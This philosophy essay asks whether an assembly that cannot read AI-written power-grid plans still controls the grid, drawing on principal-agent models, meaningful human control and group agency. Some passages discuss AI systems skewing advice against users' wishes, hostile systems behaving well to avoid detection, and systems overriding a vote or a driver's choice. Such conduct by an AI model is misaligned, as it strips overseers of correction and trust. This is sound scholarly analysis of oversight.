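Everyone might be better off if all voters were well informed, because the government would then have to follow policies that served them. But each voter would benefit from those policies whether or not she had studied the issues, so she has a reason to leave the studying to others. Downs allows exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or lobby the government. Lobbyists are the most important exception for the grid. An aluminium smelter with a huge electricity bill has good reason to pay someone to read the plans, while a household does not.

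Members of the assembly have more reason than voters to inform themselves, because one vote among several hundred decides the result much more often than one among millions. They also have staff, and reading bills is part of their job. But they can't understand the plans however much time they spend on them. The public that elects them has little reason to study the plans and couldn't understand them either, so it is poorly placed to make up for what its representatives don't know.

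### What an uninformed principal can do

A principal who can't judge projects may still be able to choose her agent. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed but note that she could raise it by recruiting and training agents carefully, or by making rules about what they may do. This seems to me the most serious objection to the claim that uninformed authority is only nominal.

The model measures who picks the plan, but control, as defined at the start, means making a difference in a direction one has set. If the members could choose between a system with an α of 0.3 and one with an α of 0.8, and knew which was which, their choice would raise their payoff by 42.75, far more than voting on individual plans does. They would get that gain by moving the grid in the direction they wanted. But they would need good grounds for their estimate of α, and an assembly that can't read the plans can't get those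 grounds by checking the plans itself.

The principal can also use her formal authority to obtain information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one of the agent's possible projects would lose her money. If the agent can prove which projects are harmless, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the bad one. An assembly could likewise reject any plan that lacked proof that no region would lose electricity for more than an hour. This works only if the members, or someone they rely on, can check the proof.

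Weber describes an older method, in which rulers kept "one expert in check by others" by having them argue in front of him before he decided. An assembly could similarly ask a rival AI system to argue against each plan. Larger groups can also be better at finding things out, even though their members are tempted to leave the work to others. If each member had an independent 1 percent chance of understanding a plan without effort, and would tell the rest, a chamber of 300 would understand it about 95 percent of the time. But if each member's chance is zero, adding members doesn't help.

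Getting information may also take more effort than it is worth. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI system's advice or solve a problem herself. Suppose a right answer is worth 100, she would be right 85 percent of the time and the system 80 percent, and the effort of working it out is equivalent to losing 10. She gets 75 on average by thinking and 80 by accepting, so she accepts advice that is less accurate than her own judgement. The paper proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently, which a parliament could do by funding members who investigate plans.

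Finally, principals can learn from results. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), consider a boss who doesn't know what a proposal is worth to her when she approves it, but finds out afterwards. An employee who gets her to approve a bad project gains once, but she may then stop trusting him and reject his later proposals. If he values the future enough, he will propose only projects that are good for her.

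Suppose that a self-serving grid plan would earn the AI system's supplier an extra $10 million, and that the assembly's trust is worth $3 million a year to the supplier. If the supplier values each year at 90 percent of the year before, losing that trust for good would cost it $27 million in today's terms, which is more than it would gain from the plan. But if the assembly has only a probability *q* of tracing the damage to the plan, the expected loss is $27 million × *q*, which deters the supplier only if *q* is above about 37 percent. If members notice high prices but can't tell which plan caused them, *q* may be well below that. Voters who judge governments by their results face a similar difficulty.

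### How AI advisers differ from employees

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegating is that employees work harder when their boss is unlikely to overrule them. An AI system doesn't need this encouragement, so an assembly can overrule it often without making it less diligent. But the people may stop trying. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes research from 2020 which found that workers have less incentive to gather information when an AI system often makes the decision, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". An organisation may therefore do better if it lets people decide, even when the AI system predicts more accurately.

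AI systems have no careers or perks either, but *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) argues that their recommendations can be skewed even if they have no intentions at all. It describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to users they infer to be wealthy, even when those users have asked them not to. A grid system could similarly favour some regions without gaining anything from it. The model applies as long as the system's recommendations differ systematically from what the assembly would want.

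A more worrying difference is that the principal in the model knows α and knows that it is positive. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system wants to help or hurt them. Suppose a helpful system's plans are worth 80 to the assembly and a hostile system's plans are worth −100. Approving them blindly makes sense only if the system is more than about 56 percent likely to be helpful. *Friend or Foe* also reports an encouraging result from 2024. If an AI system has imperfect recall, a principal who can test it often enough gets the best possible outcome, because a misaligned system either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. Nobody could test a human official that many times, but even with an AI system, the testers would have to be able to recognise a slip.

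The model also assumes that an agent who knows nothing will admit it, because a random project might be a disaster for him too. An AI system with nothing at stake might recommend a plan anyway. In the example, the assembly would then approve bad guesses in the 9.5 percent of cases where it previously did nothing. If each guess lowered its payoff by 200 on average, its expected payoff would fall by 19 (from 73.4 to 54.4 when α is 0.8).

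Informed principals in the model know about every project, but assembly members who understand a grid plan know only about that plan. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. The assembly may therefore have settled fewer than the 5 percent of cases it seemed to settle, because in some of them it was never offered the plan it would have liked best.

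If the assembly has lost real authority, that authority may have passed to the AI system's provider rather than to the system itself. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly acknowledge. If the company that supplies the grid system can adjust which plans the system favours, the company has the real authority, and the assembly's members may be rubber-stamping its decisions.

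## The view that control is responsiveness to the public's reasons

In Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever picks the plan has real authority. But who picks it may not matter if a public that wanted something different would have got a different plan. On this view, the assembly controls the grid as long as the plans respond to the public's reasons, such as a wish for lower bills, fewer blackouts or an unspoilt valley. The assembly's members don't have to understand how the system arrives at a plan.

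People control their own bodies in much this way. A woman reaching for a glass of water can't name the muscles she is using or explain how her brain coordinates them, but almost everyone would agree that she controls her arm. She would pull her hand back if she noticed a wasp in the glass. It would be odd to say that assembly members must understand a power grid better than they understand their own arms in order to control it.

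The comparison is limited because the woman, like the driver who knows nothing about hydraulics, can still predict what will happen, and the members of the assembly can't.

### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza use the term guidance control for the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. A person has it only if the process, or "mechanism", that leads them to act is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

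As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the theory, a responsive mechanism leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees from his window that someone in the street needs help. He recognises that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes him unable to act on that reason, so he lacks guidance control over staying in.

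Fischer and Ravizza ask what the mechanism would do in other circumstances, whether or not the person could bring them about. Similarly, a vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever gets the chance to drop it. If the theory applies to groups, an assembly could have guidance control through a system whose plans it never changed, as long as different reasons would have led to different plans.

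A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She sees from the evidence that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can take responsibility for that method, because she knows what she is relying on. But reasons don't affect how the coin lands, so her method is not responsive to them. The behaviour of a brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

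### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended this theory from minds to machines. Many governments and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what it was. Some philosophers of mind believe that human thinking can take place partly in tools outside the brain. If so, the mechanism behind an action could include a weapon, a self-driving car or a program that writes grid plans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the requirement of responsiveness into their tracking condition. (They turned the requirement of ownership into the tracing condition, which demands that someone understand the system and their own responsibility for it.)

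They took the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they explain with a tennis match. A viewer is watching Federer serve for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, and goes to the kitchen for coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer about to win, turns off the television and concludes that Federer is the champion. Play then resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but he doesn't *know* that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

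Nozick therefore requires a belief to follow the facts, so that the person would believe *P* if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A thermometer's mercury follows the temperature of a room in the same way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this pair of conditions twice. A system has to track the relevant facts, so that a military drone would report children near a target if they were there and not otherwise. It also has to track people's moral reasons. In the grid example, the system would write plans that protected rural areas from blackouts if the public wanted this, and the plans would change if the public stopped wanting it. It doesn't matter how many layers of software lie between people and the effects. The tracking need not be perfect, and how reliable it has to be depends on what the system is for.

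This view implies that more automation can give people more control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, discuss a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on autopilot. The driver controlled the car in one sense, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that. It did not detect a lorry crossing the road, or slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel. A car that did both by itself would have been more responsive to his reasons. Likewise, a grid system that refused to cut off hospitals might give an assembly more control than one that let members redraw every power line.

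### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system can succeed for years without tracking anything people care about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an example from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the program detected only the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

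Suppose the grid system learned its job from plans that past assemblies had liked. Those plans lowered household bills and also happened to favour the big cities, where most households were. The system might have learned to favour cities. Bills would keep falling, and the members would be pleased. But if people moved to the countryside, or voters decided to put rural hospitals first, the system would go on favouring cities. So the public would have been getting what it wanted without controlling the grid.

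A system that isn't responsive in this way fails the tracking condition, however good its results. A system can also meet the condition and still do harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon tracks her bad reasons, so she is in control of it and to blame for what it does. Similarly, a public that wanted to leave a minority without electricity could fully control a grid that did so.

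### The cowboy and the herd

Pettit's account of popular control is similar. The people's influence has to give the state a direction, but they don't have to exert it constantly. Pettit compares them to a cowboy who may let his cattle wander for hours, as long as they are heading roughly the right way, and ride in only when they stray. The cowboy controls where they go even while he is doing nothing, because he would turn them if they went wrong.

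Members of the assembly who approve one plan after another may be like the cowboy riding quietly behind a herd that is going where he wants, but they know less than he does about how to intervene. He can see his cattle, and he knows, without any theory of how cows think, that if he rides up on their left they will move to the right. The members can see roughly where the grid is going, because they notice high bills and blackouts, if often too late, but they don't know how a no vote will change its direction.

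Chin and colleagues use the similar example of a shepherd, who controls where the flock goes but not where each sheep puts its feet. They list four requirements for control.

The first is that whoever is in control can set goals and change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. The assembly can do this. It could decide to cut bills this year, then put reliability first next year.

The second is the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening described earlier. Here the AI system could make up for the assembly's poor sensing by monitoring every substation in the country.

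The third requirement is what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, or enough different responses to cope with whatever might happen. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues suggest that a society may lack it too if its elections are too far apart. Suppose twelve kinds of trouble can hit the grid, and under any single response each kind would lead to a different outcome. With *n* responses, the number of possible outcomes can't fall below 12/*n*. An assembly that can only say yes or no faces at least six outcomes, and it would need twelve responses to get the same result every time. The AI system has far more than twelve responses. Since tools count towards what their users can do, the assembly could gain the variety it lacks by using the system.

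Borrowing works only if the system also meets the last requirement, that its goals fit the assembly's. A delivery company leaves the steering to drivers who want to arrive on time, and offers them bonuses to make sure they do. Giving drivers more freedom lets them cope with more problems, but also gives them more room to pursue their own goals. The same is true when an assembly leaves the details of the grid to an AI system. So on this account, an assembly with a well-aligned system could control the grid while understanding very little about it.

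Humanity as a whole is in a weaker position, because it has no central authority, explicit goals or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people. Chin and colleagues think it can still have control, meaning a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. For example, people noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and enforced the ban. But this capacity may shrink if the same few AI systems advise everyone, because mistakes will then coincide. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 percent of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces.

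The responsiveness view faces a difficulty when the public is all of humanity. Even if a system tracked the reasons of every government on Earth, it would be unclear what tracking humanity's reasons would mean, because humanity, unlike an assembly, has no chamber where it can settle on a goal.

### Whose reasons count

Members of a public disagree, and their reasons may not combine into anything a system could track. Suppose voters fall into three equal groups. The first ranks cheap electricity above reliable electricity and reliable above clean. The second ranks reliable first, then clean, then cheap. The third ranks clean first, then cheap, then reliable. Two thirds of voters then prefer cheap to reliable, two thirds reliable to clean, and two thirds clean to cheap. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. If the voters choose first between cheap and reliable, and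 then between the winner and clean, clean wins. If they start with reliable against clean, cheap wins. Whoever chooses the order can choose the result, so an AI system that decided for itself how to combine the public's reasons would be making the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, whether they belong to designers, legislators or users. A grid system that tracked its supplier's reasons could therefore meet the tracking condition even if the public had no control over it.

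Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort the candidate reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to turn right is at the near end, her plan to get home is further along, and society's laws and norms are further still. They illustrate the scale with a rule under which a system responds to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one example, a tired driver wants to pass the scene of an accident without stopping. His car disconnects the steering wheel and the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because his wish to drive on conflicts with the duty to rescue, which is a more distant reason.

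Under such a rule, the grid system could carry out a plan that the assembly had voted down if it calculated that the vote conflicted with the members' more general resolution to cut bills. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this rule. They point out that a different policy could put individual freedom first, and they leave the choice of reasons to moral and political debate. This is sensible, but it means that we can't use tracking to determine whether a system that overrides a vote is serving the public or disobeying it.

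Veluwenkamp adds that the word "reason" is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason. But if the sky is going to stay clear, she has no normative reason to take it, because no fact about the weather counts in favour of doing so. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because drug addicts act on motivating reasons all the time but lack the ability to act on the good reasons they have to stop.

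Suppose most voters oppose a power line across a marsh because they wrongly believe it would poison their drinking water. A system that tracked their motivating reasons would keep the line out of the marsh, while one that tracked their normative reasons might build it.

Normative reasons raise a further problem. If a plan would prevent deaths in a heatwave, that is a reason for anyone to support it, including voters, the supplier and strangers abroad. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral, and classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are of this kind. A system that responds to an agent-neutral reason responds to everybody's reasons equally, so we can't tell from tracking that the public is in control and the supplier is not.

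Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the view could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but the theories of responsibility they started from would then no longer support their view. Or they could decide who is in control by the tracing condition instead of by tracking. Veluwenkamp prefers this third option.

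Motivating reasons seem the better choice for judging whether a public is in control, despite their drawback, because people exercise control through what they believe and want, even when they are mistaken. A system that built the line across the marsh might serve the voters well, but they would not control it.

### The benevolent ruler

A queen who rules without elections or courts could still read every letter and opinion poll, and change her policies whenever her subjects' reasons changed. If they wanted lower taxes and fewer roads, they would get them. Her government would track the public's reasons better than most democracies do, but most people would say that the queen is in control, because her subjects get their way only if she lets them.

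Defenders of the view can reply that tracking has to hold in a wide range of circumstances, as it did in the case of the wolves and huskies. The queen's policies would still follow her subjects' wishes if those wishes changed, but not if she lost interest or her son inherited the throne. So the subjects are not in control on a sufficiently demanding version of the tracking condition either. To meet it, they would need something to keep policy responsive if the queen's goodwill ran out, such as the power to remove her. Pettit would agree, since on his theory of freedom anyone who depends on the goodwill of a master, however kind, is unfree.

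An AI system that tries to do what the public wants is in a similar position to the queen. It might respond perfectly to the public's reasons today only because its developer trained it to, and the next software update could change that. Unlike the queen's subjects, the assembly can repeal a plan, but its members won't know when to do so if they can't tell when the system has stopped responding to the public's reasons.

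A ruler could also be kind by giving people what is good for them instead of what they ask for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues argue in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that an AI system risks disempowering users when it replaces their value judgments with its own, even if its intentions are good.

### When the system shapes the reasons

An AI system has two ways to make a power grid match what people want. If voters will accept one hour of blackouts a year and are getting five, the system could write a plan that removes the other four, or it could persuade them to accept five hours as normal.

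Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Another AI model rated the conversations so that researchers did not have to read private chats. It rated three risks, namely that a user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

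About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and the other two severe risks were rarer. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but people rarely return to a chatbot to report such things, so the true rates are probably higher. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

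In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Different kinds of users may have been giving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot.

These figures come from one company's product and mostly concern private life, so they don't show that AI systems are changing what electorates want. The users' ratings are more worrying for the responsiveness view. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted in ways they regretted. Users objected to harm only when they noticed it, so a system that tracked public approval could not detect from it that it was misleading the public.

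Social media provides more direct evidence about politics. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the site's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. Their attitudes did not shift back when they returned to a chronological feed.

Fischer and Ravizza answer this with their ownership requirement, which rules out behaviour that results from manipulation. The tracking condition uses only the other half of their theory, so it needs a further rule about where the public's reasons come from. That rule can't exclude all outside influence, since schools and newspapers shape people's reasons too. Sharma and colleagues draw the line partly by whether a person's beliefs about reality are accurate. If the same test applied to a public, the public's control would depend on what it knew about the grid, which is the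 requirement the responsiveness view was meant to avoid.

### Knowing that the system responds

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Nozick's theory has no such requirement. On his theory, a person can know something without knowing that she knows it, because her belief only has to be one that would follow the truth. If tracking worked the same way, an assembly could control the grid without realizing it.

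The two adverbs require that someone be able to show that the system responds. That person needs to know only whether the system serves the public's aims. The adverbs don't specify who must have this knowledge. If an inspector's knowledge is enough, the public also needs a reason to rely on the inspector.

A long record of success is weak evidence of tracking. Suppose the members think the system is equally likely to be tracking household bills or simply favouring cities. If helping the cities has always lowered most people's bills, both explanations predict twenty years of falling bills equally well, so the members should still think them equally likely. They would learn much more from a single year in which helping the cities meant raising most people's bills.

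### What a thermostat knows

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that seems to bring back the demand for understanding more directly. They claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that ...". Chin and colleagues rely on the theorem when they say that decision-makers need a good model of what they are trying to affect. If the assembly regulates the grid, the theorem seems to imply that the assembly needs a model of the grid.

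In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome *Z*. A good regulator keeps the outcome as steady as possible. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero if the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators must be what *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) calls a "homomorphic image" of the system, which means roughly that it behaves like a simplified copy. For example, an operator might keep the voltage steady by running one power station when demand is low, two when it is medium and three when it is high. The number of stations running then matches the level of demand, and in this sense the operator's behaviour is a model of demand.

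This proves less than the title claims. Suppose the operator has two identical stations and tosses a coin to decide which one to run when demand is low. The voltage is just as steady, but her choice no longer depends on demand alone. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Steadiness is also a strange measure of success, since the voltage in a permanent national blackout would be perfectly steady, with an entropy of zero.

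Even if every good regulator did contain a model, this would not show that it understood anything. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature and, in the theorem's sense, contains a model of that temperature, but it can't explain why the room is cold or predict tomorrow's weather. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also uses the example of a thermostat, against people who cite the theorem as evidence that machines are conscious.

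Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, even if the regulator can't observe everything. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open, so by this standard it has beliefs, though they never change. An assembly that approved every plan would be much like a doorstop. The lights might stay on, but nothing the members did would depend on the state of the grid.

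The theorem also doesn't require the model to be in any particular place. The AI system could contain it, as long as the system acts for the assembly. So neither theorem shows that members have to understand the grid.

However, the thermostat regulates the room only because whoever installed it made sure that cold turns the heating on. With the wires crossed, it would heat a hot room and leave a cold one unheated. Like the members with two buttons, an assembly voting on a plan doesn't know which vote will produce the result it wants. The members can steer the grid only if the AI system connects what they want to what happens.

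### Two assemblies with the same record

In two imagined countries, an AI system plans the electricity grid, bills have fallen for twenty years, and no member of either assembly can read a grid plan. In the first, the system takes its aims from a resolution that the assembly passes every year after public debate, and a different resolution would have led to different plans. In the second, the system favours cities, and no resolution would have changed this. The members of both assemblies know the same things. If tracking the public's reasons is enough for control, the first assembly controls the grid and the second does not. In both countries, the votes on individual plans make very little difference to whether the assembly has control.

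The assembly in the original example could be either of these, so under the bare tracking condition its members don't know whether it is in control. If responsiveness must also be demonstrable, the assembly is not yet in control, because nobody has shown that the plans would change if the public's reasons did. Its members wouldn't need to learn to read a plan for it to gain control, but someone would have to show that the system responds to the public's reasons and would keep doing so if its supplier wanted something else.

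## The view that someone must understand on the public's behalf

On this view, an assembly whose members can't read a grid plan would still control the planning system if it employed someone who can, provided that this person also accepts responsibility for what the system does. Few voters could explain how a nuclear reactor shuts down in an emergency, and most are content to rely on people who can.

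### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state this idea precisely in their tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying a system must meet two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and that other people may rightly blame or praise her for those effects because of her role. When they apply the condition to weapons, they add that the same person must meet both requirements at the same time.

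Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate what they call a responsibility gap with a weapon whose programmers know very well what it can't do. The programmers don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume military commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have had too little training with it. Nobody means any harm, but no single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it.

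The same thing could happen with a power grid. Suppose the planning system learned from mild winters and plans badly for cold ones. Its programmers know this and assume that the assembly allows for it. The assembly's members would accept the blame for a blackout, but they think the system can cope with any weather. Nobody would then be prepared for a cold January, although the programmers could have predicted the trouble.

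A law that made one minister responsible for the grid would not by itself close the gap. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not have met the tracing condition. The person named would also have needed the right training and a system that let them act on that responsibility.

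Official procedures don't guarantee understanding either. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon lists what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous drone, including whether the drone can obey the laws of war in that place, whether enemies could take over its software, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge all this just because the rules tell them to. A parliamentary committee with a checklist for grid plans would have the same difficulty.

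Kozlovski points out that the condition doesn't specify whether the responsible person must know the system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves. This is deliberate, so that designers can adapt the condition to different uses. In an example he takes from Baum and colleagues, a recruiter rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but the recruiter has good reason to think it isn't. He knows that he is rejecting the applicant but not that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination. They want such software to give reasons for its advice. Santoni de Sio has since argued that such explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

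For control, knowing what a system does seems more important than knowing why, as with the inspector's green stamp. But being "in a position to understand" is an easier condition to meet than it sounds. An engineer would meet it by having a manual that explains what the system does, even if they never opened it.

### One engineer who can read the plans

Suppose one engineer outside the assembly can predict and explain what a plan will do. Whether the public is then in control depends on who has to understand the plan.

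If one official is enough, the assembly passes easily. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording best supports this reading, because they ask for "at least one human agent", who may be a designer, an operator or a user. The engineer meets their condition as long as she sees that people may hold her to account. She must also be alive and still involved, because they want tracing to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to find someone to blame afterwards. A brilliant designer who died ten years ago therefore doesn't count.

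However, they are defining *human* control, and the engineer could work for anyone. If she worked for the supplier and put its profits first, the grid would be under meaningful human control but not public control. To ensure public control, the tracing condition would also have to require that she answer to the assembly and be able to stop a bad plan, or get the assembly to stop it. Even then, if members approved whatever she recommended, they would be rubber-stamping a person's proposals instead of a machine's. She would have the real authority, and the public would have control only if it had good grounds for relying on her.

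Understanding might instead be spread over many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of "one or more" people, but require at least one of them to meet both requirements. So they would not accept an arrangement in which the engineer supplied the understanding and the members supplied the sense of responsibility, which is how the weapon's programmers and commanders divided the two. On a looser reading that allowed this division, the assembly would meet the requirements.

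They do let people rely on each other for technical details. Modern airliners have systems that swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. He therefore depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them has done a bad job, that person may be responsible for an accident instead of the pilot. Designers must not make these checks unduly difficult. Members who send each plan to an independent inspector are behaving like a careful pilot, but they know less about the grid than he knows about his aircraft. He knows what it is supposed to do and when he may override the system.

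The most demanding reading requires the public itself to understand. The tracing condition gives this reading little support, since it concerns individual people. If the condition required most citizens to be able to read a plan, one engineer would make no difference. But people say that a bank knows its customers' balances, even though its directors have never looked at them. If groups can know things this way, the engineer's knowledge might count as the assembly's.

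### Can an assembly know something?

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some groups are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, or something that plays the same role, and that acts on its goals in line with its beliefs. Even a thermostat can qualify. Firms, courts and states also qualify because they have organised ways of forming a view and acting on it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton objected that describing groups this way is only a metaphor. He wrote that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that most industrial workers are. List thinks Quinton may be right about a class, which has no organisation, but not about a company.

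List holds that a group can be responsible for what it does only if it can make moral judgements and be guided by them, has the information it needs to judge its choices or reasonable access to it, and is free to choose. A crowd of pedestrians whose movements accidentally cause a stampede would probably fail all three tests.

List uses Pettit's example of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible. He adds that the argument for doing so has to be that the company met the conditions for responsibility, and that wanting someone to blame is not enough, because it may be an unfortunate fact that sometimes nobody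 is sufficiently responsible. Pettit similarly argues in *Responsibility Incorporated* that a corporate body can be fully fit to be held responsible when its members have excuses that the body itself lacks.

By List's standard, an assembly with the engineer on its staff has reasonable access to what she knows, since it only has to ask her. It could be responsible for a plan's effects even if no member asked. If she worked for the supplier under a vow of secrecy, the assembly would have a much better excuse. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, considers a similar excuse from a government that says it didn't know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was.

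Jennifer Lackey sets a higher standard for group knowledge in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). She argues that a group justifiably believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, those with a say in the relevant decisions, justifiably believe it. Their belief must also survive everyone disclosing their evidence. The engineer has no vote, so the assembly doesn't know what she knows until she has convinced a significant share of its members. Palermos reports in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations* (2022) that Ronald Giere denies that a research team is an agent that possesses knowledge, even though he thinks many teams produce it by dividing up the thinking.

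List's standard may be right for blame, but Lackey's is closer to what control requires. Suppose the engineer knows that a plan will leave a valley without power in a shortage, but the information stays in her files. The members will vote as they would have without her. Her knowledge can help them control the grid only if it reaches them before the vote, even if just as advice to reject the plan.

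The same is true when the missing knowledge is divided among several people. De Haan (2021), in *Collective culpable ignorance*, imagines two scientists, John and Eve, in a think tank meant to protect the world from disease. John has proved that a virus turns deadly under certain conditions, and Eve has proved that those conditions are about to arise in a particular place. Each keeps quiet for fear that someone will steal the result, and hundreds of people die in an outbreak that the two scientists could have prevented.

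John can say that he could not have foreseen the outbreak, because Eve never told him what she knew, and Eve can say the same about John. Each is to blame for not sharing, but de Haan argues that neither alone is to blame for failing to foresee the outbreak. De Haan holds that they share responsibility for that failure, because together they could easily have worked it out, although they don't form a group agent of the kind List describes.

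An engineer and a health official might fail in the same way if the engineer knew which valley would lose power and the official knew how many people there depended on ventilators at home. De Haan's argument gives a reason to blame them jointly for any deaths, but it doesn't show that they controlled what happened. They had the means to gain control but didn't use them, and neither of them was trying to cause the deaths or knew that they were coming.

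### Lawford-Smith on citizens and their states

When the assembly learns what the engineer knows, whether the public learns it too depends partly on whether citizens belong to the body that governs them.

In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith say that a group controls an action if its choice explains why the action happens. They call choosing the options wide control and choosing among them narrow control. A reading group has both, because its members draw up the list of possible books and then pick one. When a state goes to war or signs a treaty, officials usually choose the options. The assembly has a similar problem, because it can choose between the old plan and the new one, but the AI system writes the new one. The engineer could help members choose more wisely, but they would gain wide control only if she could also tell them what other plans were possible and get the system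 to write them.

The two philosophers disagree about whether voters are usually part of the state. They agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officials have, and on how far citizens deliberate together instead of just having their votes counted. Both accept that Swiss voters are part of the state.

In *Not in Their Name*, Lawford-Smith (2019) argues that when a democratic state acts, ordinary citizens are almost never among those acting. On her view, the state consists of the branches of government and the people who work for them, who number roughly 300,000 in Australia.

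Her argument starts from the idea that a state is an agent that can make moral judgements. On List and Pettit's demanding account of group agency, such an agent must be able to depart from what most of its members think, so that its decisions stay rational over time. A public that decided everything by majority vote could not do this. Suppose a third of voters want fewer blackouts, believe this requires new power lines, and support building them. Another third want fewer blackouts but think new lines are unnecessary, and oppose them. The rest believe fewer blackouts would require new lines, but they don't mind the blackouts, so they oppose the lines. Every voter is consistent, but two thirds want fewer blackouts, two thirds believe this requires new lines, and two thirds vote against building any. A series of referendums would produce this contradiction, whereas a parliament could notice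 it and give up one of the three positions.

Lawford-Smith argues that less demanding accounts don't help citizens much. Citizens may be jointly committed to something vague, such as the rule of law, but not to a particular border policy or, presumably, a particular grid plan. They may also see themselves as playing a small part in what the state does, but such a loosely connected group can't choose between options on moral grounds.

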